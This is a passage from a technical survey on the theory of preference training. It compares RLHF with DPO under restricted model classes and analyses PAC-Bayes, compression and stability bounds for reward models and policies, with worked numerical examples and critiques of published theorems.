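Suppose first that this restriction applies to the policy, while the reward model can express the true reward. Any score that puts A above C by some amount then puts B below C by the same amount. Since people prefer A to C and B to C equally often, the DPO loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, and DPO returns the uniform policy. RLHF learns the true reward and returns a policy that gives A almost all the time. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalised objective is 0.89 for RLHF and 0.67 for DPO, while the best unrestricted policy reaches 0.96. The methods differ in this example only for $\beta$ below 1/3, because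 with a stronger penalty RLHF also returns the uniform policy.

If we restrict the reward model instead, it learns a constant and RLHF returns the uniform policy, while DPO finds the unrestricted optimum.

The case with a restricted policy also casts doubt on Nika and colleagues' last entry for DPO. The term $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\Vert\pi^*)$ is 0.07 at $\beta=0.1$ and approaches zero as $\beta$ does. But DPO does not find $\pi_{\theta^*}$, and it loses a third of the reward no matter how small $\beta$ is.

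Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO, which collects new comparisons during training, can still do worse than RLHF when only the policy class is too small. They test this with a sampler designed to make DPO's gradient approximate that of the penalised objective. When the policy and reward classes are both too small but match each other, online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO, because it fits the score on responses that the current policy produces.

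Their experiments used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and treated another model's scores as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO with a weak policy and an accurate reward. Online DPO did better when the reward model was weak, whether the policy was full or weak. In the accurate-reward case, RLHF used the true reward model itself, so that comparison does not test whether RLHF can learn the reward from preferences.

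### DPO's dependence on which pairs people compare

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can leave a model worse than it was before training when the policy is too restricted to express the true reward. Like any logistic fit, DPO weights its errors by how often people compare each pair of responses. With unlimited labels, these frequencies do not matter if the policy can express the true reward, but otherwise they determine which errors remain.

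In their example, responses A, B and C have rewards 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy is uniform, and the trained policy has one parameter $\theta$, which gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising the probability of A therefore lowers that of B. If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises the probability of A to fit them. At $\beta=1$ the policy gives A 67%, B 9% and C 24% of the time, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.85. RLHF with the true reward gives B 66% of the time, and the average reward rises to 1.42.

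The failure requires very uneven counts. If the other two pairs appear equally often, DPO moves in the wrong direction only when comparisons of A with C make up more than about 65% of the data, whatever $\beta$ is. Independent draws from the uniform reference policy would produce each pair equally often, and DPO would then raise the average reward to 1.17. In Shi and colleagues' example, DPO fails even with balanced data.

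Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, that adds a free offset to the implicit reward of each training response. For a large $\beta$, RLHF's change to the policy depends only on the average product of the reward and the gradient of the reference policy's log-probability. AuxDPO requires the average product of the offsets and this gradient to be zero. The offsets can then absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, and the policy that RLHF would choose stays the same. In the example, the offsets of A and B must be equal, so they cancel when people compare A with B. The one-point reward difference between A and B then gives $\theta=-1/(2\beta)$ for any counts, provided that people compare all three pairs. At $\beta=1$ the average reward is 1.20, which is better than DPO but below RLHF's 1.42, because the approximation is accurate only for large $\beta$.

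An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answered 25.4% of questions correctly on the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. With training data from MMLU-Pro itself, the scores were 46.6% and 52.0%. It is unclear whether AuxDPO's gains come from the mechanism in the theorem. The theorem uses the same offset for a response across many comparisons. In real data, most responses appear in only one pair, so an offset can fit that pair's label. Full fine-tuning also has far more parameters than offsets. If the gradients are linearly independent, only zero offsets satisfy the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO becomes DPO. Gopalan and colleagues instead use an approximate constraint on each batch and keep the offsets away from zero.

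### Why a reward may be easier to learn than a policy

Swamy and colleagues suggest that in preference training, as in Sudoku, it can be easier to check an answer than to produce one. A few rules suffice to check a completed grid, while filling it in takes a search. A reward model adds no information about preferences, because it is fitted to the same preference pairs that would be used to train the policy directly. But if the true reward is simple, fitting it first limits the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

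A language model must also choose each token before generating the rest of the response. Shi and colleagues show that the optimal policy adjusts a token's probability according to the rewards of the endings that the reference policy is likely to reach from it. Suppose a response gets a reward of 1 if its ending is good and 0 otherwise, and the reference policy reaches a good ending half the time after one opening and 1% of the time after another. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the first opening over the second by about 50, relative to the reference policy. A reward model only has to identify a good ending, but the policy also has to learn how likely each opening is to lead to one.

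Shi and colleagues say that experiments by Swamy and colleagues with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model support this explanation. The policy needed a larger network than the reward model, and online DPO was little better than DPO when the policy class was too small. InstructGPT also paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. But many reward models use the same network as the policy with a different output layer, so the class of reward models is not necessarily simpler.

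### Sparse rewards and finite samples

Shi and colleagues use this asymmetry to derive a lower bound for two-token responses. The reward for the first token is linear in $d$ features, only $k of which have nonzero weights. Shi and colleagues fix the second token's weights at their true values, which leaves a linear problem for the first token. The reward model has to estimate $k$ nonzero weights. DPO has to estimate all $d$ weights because its target also includes the value of the likely second tokens.

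Shi and colleagues measure the mean squared error of the score differences on the training pairs. A reward model restricted to $k$ nonzero weights has an error of order $k\ln d/n$. For DPO, the error of any estimator is at least of order $d/n$ when $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, up to logarithms. They cite experiments in which 4.2% to 7.5% of the features were enough for an effective reward model. With $d = 4{,}096$ features, of which 5% matter, and ignoring constants, the reward model's error is smaller than DPO's by a factor of only 2.4.

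Finding the best $k$ features also requires searching over subsets, which is infeasible at this size. A practical alternative penalises the sum of the absolute weights, but its bound is of order $\sqrt{k\ln d/n}$. At $n=d^2$, or about 17 million pairs, this is 41 times DPO's lower bound, and the ratio grows with $n$. The theorem therefore proves no advantage for the practical method. RLHF normally fits the reward model by ordinary maximum likelihood, which also has an error bound of order $d/n$.

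In an experiment with GPT-2 Large and 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, an ordinary reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward, with the advantage appearing as the sample shrank. This supports the claim that reward models need less data, but sparse estimation cannot explain the result because neither method used it.

### Which assumptions a developer can check

The dimensions $d_R$ and $d_P$ have a clear meaning only when scores are linear in frozen features. In that case, a developer can also compute the coverage factor from the data covariance and test whether a few features predict preferences as accurately as the full set. When the whole network is trained, the parameter count is a poor substitute for $d_R$ or $d_P$.

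No finite set of comparisons can confirm that the true reward lies in a given class, because realisability concerns every possible response. But if training more layers clearly lowers the loss on held-out pairs, the smaller class was probably too restrictive. A developer can also compare the reward model's loss with that of DPO's implicit reward on the same held-out pairs, though the score with the lower loss is not necessarily more accurate on the responses that the trained policies produce.

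RLHF's advantage when the policy class is restricted also depends on reinforcement learning finding the best policy in that class. A developer can test this without new human labels by sampling from the RLHF and DPO policies and computing the learned reward minus the KL penalty for each. If both policies use the same network and the DPO policy scores clearly higher, RLHF has not found the optimum, and Shi and colleagues' guarantee does not apply to it.

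## PAC-Bayes bounds for policies trained on finitely many prompts

The comparison of RLHF with DPO assumed that RLHF can optimise the expected objective. In practice, RLHF optimises an average over $m$ prompts and $K$ sampled responses per prompt. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the difference between this average and the expected objective, even though the policy is chosen using the same samples. The bound's complexity term measures how far training has moved a distribution over parameters, so a model with many parameters does not necessarily have a large bound.

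### Prior, posterior and the basic inequality

A PAC-Bayes bound concerns a probability distribution over predictors. The prior $P$ is a distribution fixed before anyone sees the sample. The posterior $Q$ can be any distribution chosen afterwards, such as a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022) point out in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* that, despite the names, Bayes' rule need not connect the two.

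For error rates on $n$ independent pairs and any $\lambda>0$ fixed in advance, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for all posteriors at once:

$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim Q}R(\theta)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\theta\sim Q}\widehat R_n(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{8n}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

The proof has three steps:

1. For a single fixed $\theta$, Hoeffding's lemma bounds the average of $e^{\lambda(R-\widehat R_n)}$ over samples by $e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}$.
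2. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the same limit holds after averaging over $\theta\sim P$. By Markov's inequality, this average exceeds $e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$.
3. For any function $F$, the average of $F$ under $Q$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb E_P[e^F]$. Setting $F=\lambda(R-\widehat R_n)$ gives the result for every $Q$.

With the best $\lambda$, the last two terms add up to $\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta))/(2n)}$. But the best $\lambda$ depends on $Q$, which depends on the data, and $\lambda$ must not depend on the data. Versions that hold for every $Q$ without choosing $\lambda$ add a term of order $\ln n$ to the numerator.

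The union bound is the special case where $P$ is uniform over $M$ predictors and $Q$ puts all its probability on one of them, which makes the divergence $\ln M$. For continuous parameters, any single setting has zero prior probability, so $Q$ has to be spread out to keep the divergence finite. The guarantee then covers a randomised model that draws its weights from $Q$ each time it makes a prediction.

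Suppose $P$ and $Q$ are Gaussians with standard deviation $s$ in every direction, centred on the starting weights $\theta_0$ and the trained weights $\hat\theta$. Then $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\|\hat\theta-\theta_0\|^2/(2s^2)$. If each of an adapter's 4.2 million parameters moves by $s$, the divergence is 2.1 million nats, and with 60,000 pairs the bound adds about 4.2 to the error rate. For the bound to add only 0.1, the typical parameter could move by no more than 2.4% of $s$. A larger $s$ lowers the divergence, but the added noise can make the model rank pairs less accurately.

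### Two KL divergences

The complexity term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ compares distributions over parameters, whereas the training penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ compares distributions over responses to each prompt. The complexity term is a single number for the whole training run, and its effect shrinks as the sample grows. The penalty is part of the training objective, and more data do not reduce it.

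The penalty for diverging from the reference policy can be large while the PAC-Bayes complexity term is small, and vice versa. If 100 policies each diverge from the reference policy by 50 nats in their responses, selecting one of them adds $\ln 100\approx4.6$ nats of complexity under a uniform prior over the 100. Conversely, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but leaves every response probability unchanged. The penalty therefore stays the same, but the divergence between narrow Gaussians around the old and new weights can be huge.

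If parameters are drawn from $Q$ and a response is then drawn from the policy they define, the resulting distribution over responses has KL divergence at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ from the one that $P$ produces, by the data-processing inequality. A small $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ therefore keeps the response distributions close when averaged over parameters. The inequality gives no upper limit on $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, so monitoring the KL penalty during RLHF does not provide a value for the complexity term.

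### When the reference policy can serve as the prior

In one setting the two divergences coincide. In a bandit problem without prompts, a learner picks one of several actions and sees its reward. Flynn and colleagues take the class of policies that always choose the same action. A distribution over these policies is simply a distribution over actions, in other words a stochastic policy. If the prior is the behaviour policy $b$ that collected the data, maximising the PAC-Bayes lower bound on reward means maximising

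$$\widehat r_{\mathrm{IS}}(\pi)-\frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|b),$$

where $\widehat r_{\mathrm{IS}}$ is the importance-sampling estimate, which weights each observed reward by $\pi/b$. The solution is proportional to $b\,e^{\lambda \widehat r_{\mathrm{IS}}}$, so $1/\lambda$ has the role of $\beta$.

The estimate is reliable only if the weights are moderate. With 60,000 logged choices among ten equally likely actions, no weight exceeds 10. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound for $\lambda=100$ and 95% confidence is then at most 0.074 below the estimate. But a typical 500-token text response can have a weight of $e^{250}$, which makes the bound useless.

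Developers can clip large importance weights. If rewards are non-negative, clipping can only lower the estimated reward, so a lower bound remains valid without a correction. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026) use the same argument for simulated control tasks in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*. Successive steps in these tasks depend on one another, so their bound also contains the mixing time, which measures how quickly the states stop depending on the starting point. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, smooths the importance weights and uses PAC-Bayes to analyse several such corrections.

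With prompts, the two divergences are no longer equivalent. A deterministic policy now assigns a response to every prompt. If the prior draws each of these responses independently from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the posterior draws them from $\pi$, the parameter divergence is the sum of the policy divergences over prompts. Over the $m$ training prompts alone, this sum is $m\bar D$, where $\bar D$ is the average policy divergence on those prompts. The complexity term is then at least $\sqrt{\bar D/2}$, however large $m$ is. For $\bar D=8$ nats, this lower bound is 2, which exceeds the full reward range of 0 to 1.

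Keeping the policy closer to the reference does not solve this. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy with average divergence $\bar D$ from the reference can gain at most $\sqrt{\bar D/2}$ in average reward on the training prompts. The bound subtracts at least as much, so the reward it guarantees for the trained policy never exceeds the reference policy's measured reward on those prompts.

A prior over weights avoids the sum. It can be centred on the reference model's weights if that model was fixed without using the sample in the bound. This condition fails if supervised fine-tuning used the same prompts. It can also fail in multi-round training when each round's policy becomes the next reference, unless every round uses new prompts.

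Developers can instead split the data, using one part to choose the prior and the other to compute the bound. Flynn and colleagues found some reward bounds surprisingly tight with such priors, and one algorithm learned randomised neural-network policies with non-vacuous guarantees. In the extreme case, training uses only the first part and the posterior equals the prior, so the divergence is zero and the bound is an ordinary test bound on held-out data.

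### A bound for a variational reward model

*VRM* has a complexity term with the same kind of sum. Its reward model first infers random hidden variables: a set of weights on objectives such as helpfulness and honesty, which depends on the prompt, and a set of semantic features for each response. It then computes the score from these variables. Let $D_i$ be the total KL divergence of the inferred variables from their priors on training pair $i$. The theorem bounds the error rate on new pairs by

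$$\widehat R_n+\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n D_i+\ln(1/\delta)+\frac52\ln n+8}{2n-1}}.$$

With 64,000 pairs and every $D_i$ equal to zero, the square root is only 0.017. But the features of the two responses would then have the same distribution, so the model could not distinguish them, and at least half of its rankings would count as errors. Pinsker's inequality shows that the error on pair $i$ is at least $\frac12-\sqrt{D_i/2}$. Averaging this over pairs shows that the training error plus the square root is always at least one half.

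The bound therefore can't guarantee better accuracy than coin-flipping, whatever the dataset or network. It also omits the complexity of the network weights, which training fits to the same pairs. *VRM* claims a tighter bound than for an ordinary reward model, but an error bound that never falls below 50% cannot explain better predictions, so the evidence for the method is purely experimental. With a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its accuracy on a cleaned subset of UltraFeedback was 92.4%, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary reward model.

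### Three sources of error in RLHF

Tang and colleagues bound the difference between the objective a developer measures and the one that uses the true reward. The measured objective $\widehat J$ averages over $m$ prompts and $K$ responses per prompt, using the learned reward and the log-ratio $\ell_\theta=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ clipped to $[-\tau,\tau]$. Clipping prevents a few extreme responses from dominating the estimated KL penalty.

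For a policy fixed before the evaluation, with rewards between 0 and 1, their theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\widehat J(\theta)-J(\theta)|\le(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2m}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2mK}}\right)+C_\theta\,\varepsilon_r+\beta\,\mathbb E\big[(|\ell_\theta|-\tau)_+\big].$$

Here $J$ is the KL-penalised objective with the true reward, and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The first term is the sampling error. Each response contributes a reward between 0 and 1 and a penalty between $-\beta\tau$ and $\beta\tau$, so its total range is $1+2\beta\tau$. For $m=1{,}000$, $K=4$, $\beta=0.05$, $\tau=10$ and 95% confidence, this range is 2 and the sampling error is at most 0.14, half of which comes from the penalty.

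The second term is the reward shift. Here $\varepsilon_r$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, and $C_\theta=\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ is the coverage coefficient from the change of measure, now taken over prompts and responses jointly. With $C_\theta=5$ and $\varepsilon_r=0.1$, this term is 0.5, half the range of the reward. Training the policy on more prompts or samples does not reduce it.

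Tang and colleagues also bound $C_\theta$ by the product of a prompt factor and a response factor. If coding questions make up 5% of the prompts in the preference data but 40% of those in use, the prompt factor is 1.9, even if the policy has not changed. The response factor is a maximum over prompts, so a single unusual prompt can make it very large.

A developer cannot normally calculate $\varepsilon_r$ from preference labels, because they determine each prompt's scores only up to an additive constant. This constant cancels in the suboptimality bounds but not here, because the theorem concerns the value of a single policy. For example, a reward model that is 0.1 too high everywhere ranks every pair correctly but overstates the objective by 0.1.

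The third term, the clipping error, can be larger than the other two. In the summarisation experiments described earlier, DPO moved a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model 44.9 nats from its reference policy. At that distance, with $\tau=10$ and $\beta=0.05$, the term is at least 1.7. Large log-ratios in the policy's own responses are mostly positive, so clipping usually understates the penalty and makes the policy look better than it is. Clipping importance weights has the opposite effect, which is safer.

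### The cost of choosing a checkpoint

The data-dependent theorem averages each quantity over a posterior $Q$ and replaces $\ln(4/\delta)$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(8/\delta)$. The prior $P$ must be independent of the prompts and responses used in the evaluation.

Suppose a developer saves 100 checkpoints, evaluates them all on the same 1,000 prompts and keeps the best. With a uniform prior over the checkpoints, the divergence is $\ln 100$, and the sampling error rises from 0.14 to 0.21. With 10,000 checkpoints it would be 0.25. The reward-shift and clipping terms have no added complexity penalty, but they must be calculated for the selected policy. Selecting for high learned reward can favour checkpoints whose true reward the reward model overestimates.

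These figures hold only if the checkpoints were trained without the 1,000 evaluation prompts, so the result is a validation-set bound. If training used the same prompts, the checkpoints depend on the sample, and the prior cannot be uniform over them. The posterior could then differ from a valid prior by at most 15 nats, or about 21 bits, even to keep the sampling error below 0.3.

The published proof also uses the $\lambda$ that is best for $Q$, although $\lambda$ must be fixed before $Q$ is known. This doesn't affect the checkpoint result, because the divergence is $\ln 100$ whichever checkpoint is selected. For a general posterior, the standard correction adds a few nats to the numerator when $m=1{,}000$.

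### The advice on clipping

Raising the threshold $\tau$ increases the sampling term at a rate of $2\beta\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the sum of the two square roots in the fixed-policy bound. It reduces the clipping term at a rate of $\beta$ times the share of responses with $|\ell_\theta|>\tau$. The two rates are equal when that share is $2\alpha$, so the recommended threshold does not depend on $\beta$.

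With 1,000 prompts and four responses each, Tang and colleagues' rule clips the 14% of responses with the largest absolute log-ratios, and with 100,000 prompts it clips 1.4%. They acknowledge that the theorem does not cover choosing the threshold from the evaluation sample. A developer could instead list 20 thresholds in advance and include the choice in a union bound, which adds $\ln 20\approx3$ nats.

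The rule minimises an upper bound, which need not minimise the error. Suppose log-ratios are normally distributed with a mean of 20 nats and a standard deviation of 5. For $\beta=0.05$, the rule sets $\tau$ to about 25.4, which reduces the sum of the sampling and clipping terms to 0.27, from 0.64 at $\tau=10$. At this threshold, clipping biases the objective by 0.018, whereas the standard error of the average penalty without clipping would be at most 0.008. Not clipping would therefore give the developer a more accurate estimate, even though the bound would then be infinite.

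Rare, very large log-ratios could change the result, since they can make an unclipped average unstable. A developer can check for this by comparing the bias from clipping with the standard error of the unclipped average on the same sample. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the terms, so the theorem cannot distinguish these cases.

### More prompts or more samples per prompt

If every response costs the same, Tang and colleagues' bound is smallest with one response per prompt. Spreading 4,000 responses over 4,000 prompts instead of 1,000 lowers the sampling term from 0.14 to 0.094. This advice does not depend on the looseness of the bound. The variance of the estimate is

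$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{prompt}}}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{response}}}{mK},$$

where the first variance is between the mean values of different prompts and the second is between responses to the same prompt. With $mK$ fixed, raising $m$ reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

Reading a new prompt also takes computation, which several responses can share. If reading a prompt takes $c$ times as much computation as generating a response, using the bound to choose the number of responses per prompt gives $K=c^{2/3}$, or one response if $c$ is below 1. For a prompt with a long document and $c=8$, this gives four responses.

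That formula comes from a loose step in the proof. Averaging the $K$ responses to each prompt first gives $m$ independent averages with the same range of $1+2\beta\tau$, so a single use of Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error by $(1+2\beta\tau)\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$. In the example, this bound is 0.086 instead of 0.14, or 0.13 instead of 0.21 when choosing among 100 checkpoints. The improved bound does not contain $K$, so minimising it would always give one response per prompt, even when reading the prompt is very expensive.

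Tang and colleagues also give a rule based on the two variances, $K=\sqrt{c\,\sigma^2_{\mathrm{response}}/\sigma^2_{\mathrm{prompt}}}$, again with a minimum of 1. This rule minimises the variance of the estimate and is the better guide. For $c=8$, it gives about six responses if the response variance is four times the prompt variance, and one or two if the response variance is a quarter of the prompt variance. A pilot run with at least two responses per prompt is enough to estimate both variances.

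This advice concerns measuring a policy's value. Training may need more samples per prompt. GRPO, for example, reinforces responses based on how they compare with others to the same prompt, so it cannot work with $K=1$.

### What compression bounds certify

The union bound with unequal weights, which measured complexity by compressed size, is a PAC-Bayes bound. Its prior assigns probability $2^{-b}$ to a model that takes $b$ bits to describe, so the complexity is $b\ln2$ nats. The guarantee applies to the compressed model, which may perform worse than the original.

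According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), such methods gave the first non-vacuous bounds for networks trained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet. A later bound guaranteed an error rate of at most 40.9% for the image classifier MobileViT. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues combined fine-tuning, quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits) and other techniques to obtain non-vacuous bounds for language models as large as LLaMA 2.

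A rough calculation shows why this can work for pretraining. Seven billion weights at 4 bits each take 28 billion bits, or about 19 billion nats. LLaMA 2 was trained on two trillion tokens, so the square-root term is 0.07. Mixing 10% of a uniform distribution into the predictions caps the otherwise unbounded loss on a token at 12.7 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000. The bound then adds about 0.9 nats to the training loss. For comparison, uniform guessing has a loss of 10.4 nats.

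Tokens in a document are not independent, so the proof uses martingales, which allow each token to depend on the earlier ones. The resulting bound applies to the average loss on new next tokens drawn after the contexts in the training text. It does not cover entirely new documents, and a low next-token loss does not show that people prefer a model's answers.

With less data, the weights take too many bits to store for the bound to be useful. For one billion 4-bit weights and two billion tokens, the same calculation adds 10.6 nats, more than the loss from uniform guessing. *Requential Coding* (2026) shortens the description by using training data that the models generate themselves. For models trained on two billion tokens, its bounds improve with model size, as the true test loss does. The previous state of the art (Finzi et al., 2025) used 4-bit quantisation. Even an idealised version of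 that approach was competitive only for small models trained on unusually large amounts of data for their size.

### Could compression work for preference training?

Preference datasets are far smaller, so a description of all the weights would make the bound vacuous. But the reference model is fixed before preference training, so the description only has to cover the update. To keep the added error at 10 percentage points with 60,000 pairs, the description can be at most about 1,700 bits, enough for just over 100 parameters at 16 bits each. A model that was wrong on 28% of the training pairs would then have a guaranteed error of at most 38%.

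*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trains very few parameters, using rewards checked by a program. It is an open question whether a policy can learn much from preferences with so small an update. Because the policy generates its answers at random, the paper also has to deal with an average over a vast number of possible texts. It fixes the sampling noise in advance, so that each prompt and noise value determine one answer.

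Another way to limit complexity is to keep the weights fixed and optimise the prompt's instructions. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) argues that this search needs an informative prior because the number of possible prompts is enormous. For 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, a uniform prior gives a complexity of 576 nats. Using a language model as the prior reduces the complexity to 100 nats if ordinary instructions average 2 nats per token under that model. With 1,000 examples, the added term in the bound then falls from 0.54 to 0.23.

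*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) is closer to preference training, since a judge can serve as a reward model. But none of these papers gives a compression bound for a policy trained by DPO or RLHF.

For DPO, such a bound could cover the share of unseen pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly, subject to the limits on what that accuracy means for generated text. For RLHF, it could cover the learned reward on new prompts. With verifiable rewards, the program that checks answers supplies the target reward itself, so the bound has no reward-shift term. An RLHF bound would still have one, and in the example above that term is 0.5 even if the policy update compresses to a single bit.

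## Bounds that follow the training algorithm

VC and Rademacher bounds cover every predictor in a class, including many that training would never reach. Gradient descent starts from the reference model and usually stops after a few passes over the data, so a bound on its output alone could be much smaller. One approach treats the distribution of stochastic gradient descent's output as a PAC-Bayes posterior. Others measure how much the trained model depends on any single example, or track the score of each preference pair through training.

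### Uniform stability

Let $A(S)$ be the predictor that an algorithm returns for a sample $S$ of $n$ preference pairs, and let $S^{(i)}$ be a sample that differs from $S$ only in pair $i$. The algorithm is uniformly stable with parameter $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stab}}$ if

$$\big|\ell(A(S);z)-\ell(A(S^{(i)});z)\big|\le\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stab}}$$

for every sample, every replacement and every pair $z$.

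The expected generalisation gap is then at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stab}}$. To see why, let the replacement $z_i'$ be a fresh draw from the same distribution. The expected loss on $z_i'$ is the expected population loss for $A(S)$, which was trained without $z_i'$, and the expected training loss for $A(S^{(i)})$, which was trained with it. These two losses differ by at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stab}}$, so the bound holds however many predictors the class contains.

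A linear reward model with a penalty on its weights is a simple example of stable training. Suppose the difference vectors have length at most $B$, and training minimises the average logistic loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$. Replacing one of the $n$ pairs changes the gradient by at most $2B/n$. Since the curvature is at least $\lambda$, the minimiser moves by at most $2B/(\lambda n)$, and the loss on any pair changes by at most $2B^2/(\lambda n)$. With 60,000 pairs, $B=1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the last bound is 0.0033 nats, whatever the number of features.

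If we average the change over samples instead of taking the worst case, the average equals the gap exactly. It is about 0.27 nats in the earlier example with six million random directions, where two-sided uniform bounds fail.

For a guarantee that holds with probability $1-\delta$, McDiarmid's inequality adds a term of order $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stab}}\sqrt n$, which does not shrink as $n$ grows if $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stab}}$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$, the usual rate for deep preference models. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* therefore uses a sharper inequality by Bousquet and colleagues, which multiplies $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stab}}$ only by logarithmic factors and adds a separate term of order $1/\sqrt n$.

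### Early stopping as capacity control

Stopping early can replace the weight penalty. Run gradient descent from zero on the same linear reward model without a penalty, for $T$ steps of size $\eta\le4/B^2$. Because the logistic loss is convex, a step on the same data never moves two weight vectors further apart. Replacing one pair adds at most $2\eta B/n$ to the distance at each step, so

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{stab}}\le\frac{2B^2\,\eta T}{n}.$$

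Training for longer increases this bound but fits the data better. After $T$ steps, the training loss exceeds that of any weight vector of length $\Lambda$ by at most $\Lambda^2/(2\eta T)$. The sum of this excess and the bound is smallest when $\eta T=\Lambda\sqrt n/(2B)$, where it equals $2\Lambda B/\sqrt n$. This is the Rademacher capacity term for weight vectors of length at most $\Lambda$. With $\Lambda B=10$ and 60,000 pairs, the minimum is 0.08 nats. If $B=1$ and $\eta=1$ as well, training reaches this minimum after about 1,200 steps.

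The argument requires the loss to be convex. In a deep network, a gradient step can push two runs apart, so the distance between them can grow much faster than linearly with the number of steps.

### Policy training with a known reward

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applies uniform stability to policy training on $m$ prompts. The true reward is linear, $r(x,y)=\theta^*\cdot\phi(x,y)$, with $\|\phi\|\le B$ and $\|\theta^*\|\le\Lambda$, and the learner knows the reward of every response. The policies have the form $\pi_\theta\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi}$, and the analysis sets $\beta=1$ by dividing the reward by $\beta$.

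This analysis does not use preference labels. The bound covers only the error from using finitely many prompts, so label noise and errors in a learned reward model would add further error. The training objective also averages over all possible responses, which removes the error from sampling only $K$ of them.

With an exact reward, $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the best policy for each prompt, so $\theta^*$ maximises the training objective whatever prompts the sample contains. The gradient at any other $\theta$ is $V_S(\theta)(\theta^*-\theta)$, where $V_S(\theta)$ is the covariance of the features under $\pi_\theta$, averaged over the training prompts. Training can therefore stop short of $\theta^*$ only if there is some direction in which the features do not vary for any training prompt.

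The paper's Theorem 1 assumes that the expected covariance is at least $\sigma$ in every direction, for every policy in the search region. With probability at least $1-\delta$, training then has no stationary point other than $\theta^*$ within a radius of $R=3\Lambda$, provided that

$$m>\frac{128B^4}{\sigma^2}\left(\ln\frac1\delta+d\,\ln\frac{432RB^5}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

This condition is very hard to meet. A vector of length at most $B$ has a total variance of at most $B^2$ over its $d$ directions, so $\sigma$ cannot exceed $B^2/d$. The theorem therefore requires the number of prompts to be at least $128d^3$ times a logarithm. For $\Lambda B=1$, that is about 2 billion prompts at $d=100$ and 200 trillion at $d=4{,}096$. In practice $\sigma$ would be even smaller, because the search region includes policies that nearly always give the same response, and their features hardly vary.

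Far fewer prompts can be enough, because $V_S$ only has to be invertible. At $d=100$, 100 prompts, each with two possible responses, identify $\theta^*$ if their feature differences are linearly independent.

### Feature coverage

Li and colleagues also treat the case in which the prompts leave some directions untested. They assume that the feature vector of every prompt-response pair lies in the span of the tested directions, apart from a remainder of length at most $\varepsilon_m$, which must shrink at least as fast as $1/m$. Under this feature-coverage assumption, they prove that the suboptimality under the KL-penalised objective is of order $m^{-1/2}$, up to logarithms, and describe the bound as dimension-free.

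However, its constant contains the reciprocal of the smallest positive eigenvalue of $V_S$. If the prompts test $k$ directions, this eigenvalue is at most $B^2/k$, so the stability term is at least of order $\sqrt{k/m}$. With 100 tested directions, a million prompts, $\Lambda=B=1$ and 95% confidence, that term is at least 15, while rewards can differ by at most 2.

The feature-coverage assumption implies a much stronger result, with a shorter proof. A stationary point differs from $\theta^*$ only in untested directions, so its reward error is at most $4\Lambda\varepsilon_m$ for every response. The earlier bound, which is quadratic in reward error, then limits the suboptimality to at most $8\Lambda^2\varepsilon_m^2$, which is of order $1/m^2$. With $\varepsilon_m=1/m$, $\Lambda=1$ and 1,000 prompts, the suboptimality is below 0.00001. The slower rate arises because the proof compares each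 policy's value with a training average, which introduces sampling error that would cancel if the policies were compared directly. The stronger result therefore depends mainly on the coverage assumption, which has to hold for every prompt that users might type.

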